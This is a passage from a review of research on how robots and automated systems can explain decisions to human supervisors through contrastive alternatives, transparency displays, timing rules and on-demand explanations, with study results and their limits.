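Love and colleagues report that giving the reason helped people predict what the robot would do, but that adding the counterfactual cancelled this benefit. They suggest that the extra sentence may have overloaded people. It may also have given the false impression that the robot would rather have talked to Person B than Person A. Similarly, a supervisor who reads "the robot would have taken the stairs" could wrongly conclude that the robot preferred the stairs.

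The differences are very small, though. A Welch test on the published averages gives a t of 0.7 for adding the reason and 0.9 for adding the counterfactual, and neither is close to significant. The paper's regressions give p-values below 0.05 for both, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that counterfactuals do harm and no evidence that they help. The program found each reason by searching for changes that would have altered the decision, so a counterfactual search can be useful even if nobody sees the counterfactual.

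### Using the foil to shorten an explanation

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the foil to decide what to leave out of an explanation. A BDI agent is a program that chooses its actions using representations of beliefs, desires and intentions. In the paper's example, an agent that wants coffee can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, better coffee from a colleague's office, or expensive coffee from a shop. It starts by getting its own staff card.

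A full explanation of this action has six parts:

- The agent wants kitchen coffee.
- A staff card is available.
- The agent has its own card.
- The colleague, Ann, is not in her office.
- The agent prefers its own card to someone else's.
- The agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If someone asks why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's, only two of the explanation's six parts remain: the agent has its own card, and it prefers to use that one. The other four would apply to either card. How much shorter the explanation gets depends on the alternative. Under the same rules, comparing the action with going to the shop would leave all six parts, because the two plans diverge at the first choice.

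Winikoff tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans. Once full explanations had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer. For a robot with many goals, contrastive explanations could therefore be much shorter than full ones.

Winikoff then gave 104 people online descriptions of six decisions, three by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none. Median trust with contrastive explanations, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone. With full explanations it was significantly lower, between 3.0 and 3.2 for both. People who saw no explanation gave medians of 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from those of either other group. So contrastive explanations may only have avoided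 the loss of trust caused by the longer, full ones. In two of the six scenarios, people who saw full explanations were also less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw none.

All participants also compared the two kinds of explanation directly. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in another two, and had no clear preference in the rest. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the alternative was flipping the pancake by throwing it, so the contrastive explanation left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suspects that people had not been thinking about throwing it, and so were not wondering why the robot didn't.

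Leaving out what the options have in common is also risky for a supervisor. Both the ramp and the stairs make sense only if the injured person is still on the floor above, so a comparison of the two routes would not mention that assumption. If the robot has the wrong floor, the explanation would not reveal the mistake. Winikoff's experiment could not test for this sort of problem because its systems were trustworthy.

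### When extra information slows people down

Human-factors researchers call a display transparent if it shows what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent systems. Only two found that more transparency increased mental workload. In the others that reported workload, it stayed the same or fell.

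The effect on speed was less consistent. When people responded to a system's proposals, extra information slowed them down in one experiment and sped them up in two, while a fourth found no difference. When people supervised a system and stepped in where necessary, extra information tended to speed up their responses and improve their awareness of the situation.

There were exceptions. In one experiment, licensed nuclear operators supervised a program that ran a whole plant. Operators with separate displays of the program's activities noticed fewer problems in the plant than operators without them, and van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the displays drew attention away from the plant. In another, more text from a robot in a maze raised its supervisors' workload without improving their performance. Where an explanation appears may therefore matter as much as its length. Only four of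 the 17 experiments used experts, and some had very few participants.

A later experiment did use experts. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (2024), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret a ship's system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The experiment covered 16 simple and complex traffic situations and four levels of transparency. More transparency improved the navigators' awareness of the situation without adding to their workload, but showing the system's reasoning made them take longer to understand its plans. Complex traffic made the task harder, but transparency kept it from reducing their understanding of the system's reasoning. This fits a remark by one mariner in the earlier ship study that the explanation was hardly needed in a simple encounter. The navigators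 did not have to decide whether to override the system, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra time was worth it.

Reasoning slowed the navigators down, whereas plan comparisons had sped up the students in the vehicle task. One likely reason for the difference is that the students would otherwise have had to do the calculations themselves. Gegoff and colleagues found that students decided faster and reported less workload when the graphs also showed how the system had calculated its scores. The navigators may have had to interpret the reasoning in addition to everything else they were doing. If so, an alternative saves time when it replaces work the supervisor would have done anyway.

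In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject a recommended vehicle. People with 12 seconds were less accurate and reported more workload. More transparency improved accuracy, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure. The fifteen seconds in the van are closer to the 12-second condition.

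Researchers also disagree about the average benefit. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites reviews and meta-analyses in which more transparency was associated with more accurate use, without increasing time or workload. But Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. That doesn't mean transparency has no effect. The displays studied range from bar graphs to talking robots, so an average across them is a poor predictor of how well any one design works.

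### Choosing the moment

A robot can also save the supervisor's time by explaining only some of its decisions. In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues developed a rule for choosing which decisions to explain and tried it in a computer game. The player searches a maze for buried treasure while drones with unreliable detectors fly ahead. The drones recommend a path, which changes as they gather more readings. An explanation should be most useful when the path changes suddenly, because that can confuse the player.

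The rule uses value of information theory, which compares what a piece of information is worth with what it costs. It calculates the value of an explanation as:

V = max(αD, βT, γD + κT)

D is the difference between the reward the system predicts for its new path and the reward the player expects from the path they have in mind. T measures how much the two paths differ. The Greek letters are weights the designers choose. The robot explains itself only if V exceeds the penalty for interrupting the player, which the designers also have to set.

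To calculate T, the program counts the squares that are on only one of the two paths, giving nearby squares more weight. Suppose a square's weight is multiplied by 0.8 for each step of distance, and each path has two squares that the other lacks. If these squares are one and two steps away, T is 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.64 = 2.88. If they are nine and ten steps away, T is only about 0.48. If the expected rewards are equal, T has a weight of 1 and the interruption cost is 1, the robot would explain the first change but not the second.

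The program can't observe which path the player has in mind, so it assumes they still expect to follow the last recommendation they received.

To test the timing, Luebbers and colleagues showed videos of the game to ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction. The students rated how useful an explanation would be at various moments, from 1 to 5. Explanations on every turn averaged 2.34, explanations every four turns averaged 2.74, and the same number of explanations timed by the rule averaged 4.16. The difference is large, but the ratings reflect only what ten people watching a video thought would be useful.

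This rule has a serious limitation for a supervisor because it responds to disagreement between the robot and the person, regardless of who is right. If the supervisor expected the robot to take the stairs because the camera shows that they are sound, the robot would argue for the ramp. If the supervisor also expected the ramp, the robot would stay silent, even if it had chosen the ramp only because of dust on its sensor.

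### Four ways to compare the same two paths

Luebbers and colleagues then had 91 people play the game online, with explanations timed by the rule. Each explanation compared the new path with the old one, in one of four ways:

- **Overall result:** how many treasures the player could expect to find in total on each path
- **Next result:** how many moves each path would take to reach a treasure
- **Whole map:** the chance of finding treasure at every location, before and after the latest readings
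- **Two locations:** the same chances, but only at the ends of the old and new paths

A fifth group saw no explanations.

| Explanation | Moves that followed the advice | The same, on turns with an explanation | Treasures found | Seconds per move, on turns with an explanation | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall result | 85% | 56% | 9.3 | 1.7 | 4.15 |
| Next result | 82% | 55% | 8.5 | 1.7 | 3.94 |
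| Whole map | 71% | 41% | 7.0 | 2.5 | 5.23 |
| Two locations | 75% | 50% | 7.8 | 3.4 | 4.80 |
| None | 71% | 49% | 6.3 | 1.9 | 4.87 |

(For the group without explanations, the figures in the third and fifth columns are for turns when the rule would have triggered one.)

People who saw the results of each path followed the advice more often and decided faster than people who saw the chances of finding treasure. But on the questionnaire they reported less trust in the drones and found the explanations harder to interpret, so a designer who relied on those answers would have expected them to follow the advice less often and decide more slowly.

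Following the advice made sense in this game because the drones knew more than the player, and the people who followed it most found the most treasure. If the advice had been bad, the same explanations would probably have done harm. Luebbers and colleagues warn about this, noting that explanations based on results leave little room to question their accuracy. They recommend these explanations when the robot is much more competent than the person or when a decision is urgent, and recommend showing the underlying facts when the person has expertise that the robot lacks.

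That advice is sensible for a teammate, but a supervisor is needed mainly when the robot is wrong, which the robot may not be able to detect. Luebbers and colleagues propose an augmented reality design in which the drone's confidence determines which kind of explanation appears, so a drone that was confident but wrong would show the more persuasive kind.

### Who should choose the foil

In this game, the system used a model of the player's expectations to choose which alternative to show. A system can also choose without such a model, or let the supervisor choose.

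| Who chooses the foil | What it costs the supervisor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Reading time only | The supervisor may never have considered that alternative |
| The supervisor | Time to think of a question, then reading time | The supervisor may not know what to ask |
| A model of the supervisor | Reading time only | The model may be wrong about what the supervisor expected |

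The evidence for letting the system alone choose the alternative is mixed. This worked well for the delivery robot, where people could check the alternatives against their own priorities, so it hardly mattered whether they had already thought of those alternatives. It worked less well for the ship, where three of the four mariners wanted to choose the alternative themselves, and for Winikoff's pancake example.

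Letting the supervisor choose the alternative guarantees that the comparison covers something they care about. Winikoff recommends it for this reason but did not test it. Both groups in the CE-MRS experiment chose their own alternatives, so the experiment can't show whether choosing helped. Choosing also takes time. In the van, typing "Why not wait for the rescue team?" could use up half of the fifteen seconds. Choosing from a few buttons with likely alternatives would be faster.

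Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with predicted foils is the best evidence for modelling what people expect. But its comparison group saw no foil, so it doesn't show that predicting the foil is better than letting people choose it.

The assumption that people expect the last recommendation is also fairly crude. It makes sense for a player who gets all their information from the drones. A supervisor with a camera feed may have changed their mind since that recommendation, and there is no earlier recommendation to use for the robot's first decision.

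When the supervisor hasn't stated a foil, Winikoff suggests keeping every reason that matters for at least one plausible foil. This avoids guessing the wrong one, but it can make the explanation long again, which the contrast was meant to prevent. In the coffee example, it would restore all six parts, because going to the shop is a plausible foil.

### Waiting for the supervisor to ask

Explanations on demand take no time or attention from a supervisor who doesn't want them. One objection is that supervisors who trust the robot too much won't ask for explanations, although they need them most.

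The closest test so far is a pair of experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, in which people asked for the detailed comparison in 41 percent of missions. Asking caused no delay and added no clutter, yet about 16 percent of people in the first experiment and 24 percent in the second never asked. People mostly asked when a mission looked difficult. In the first experiment, they asked only slightly more often when a mistake would cost them more money (40 percent of missions, compared with 37).

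This is a problem if the missions the robot gets wrong don't look difficult. In a block of 50 missions, the program was wrong ten times. If people's requests were unrelated to whether it was wrong, they would have seen the detailed comparison for only about four of those ten.

Having to choose may also take effort. People in the first experiment reported more workload in the block where they could choose, even though it had half as many missions. Tatasciore and colleagues also describe an earlier study with a more favourable result. People in that study asked for details in 68 percent of trials. Compared with people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, they were about as accurate, trusted the system more and decided faster, which is unsurprising because they skipped some of the steps.

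None of these figures shows whether the most trusting people asked the least. In Negrilă's Delft thesis, requests for extra information were only weakly related to trust, but the group had about 20 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The objection is therefore plausible but unproven. Even people who want to ask may struggle to think of questions, as in Fouilhé and colleagues' 2026 pilot study.

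A robot could answer questions at any time and also show some alternatives unprompted. It would need a trigger that doesn't depend on the supervisor's doubts, because a supervisor who expects the ramp has no reason to ask about it. For example, the robot could show an alternative when a single uncertain reading, such as the 82 percent estimate for the stairs, could reverse its decision. The counterfactual search already finds such readings. But if the robot's decisions are often this close, the supervisor will see alternatives so often that they may stop reading them.
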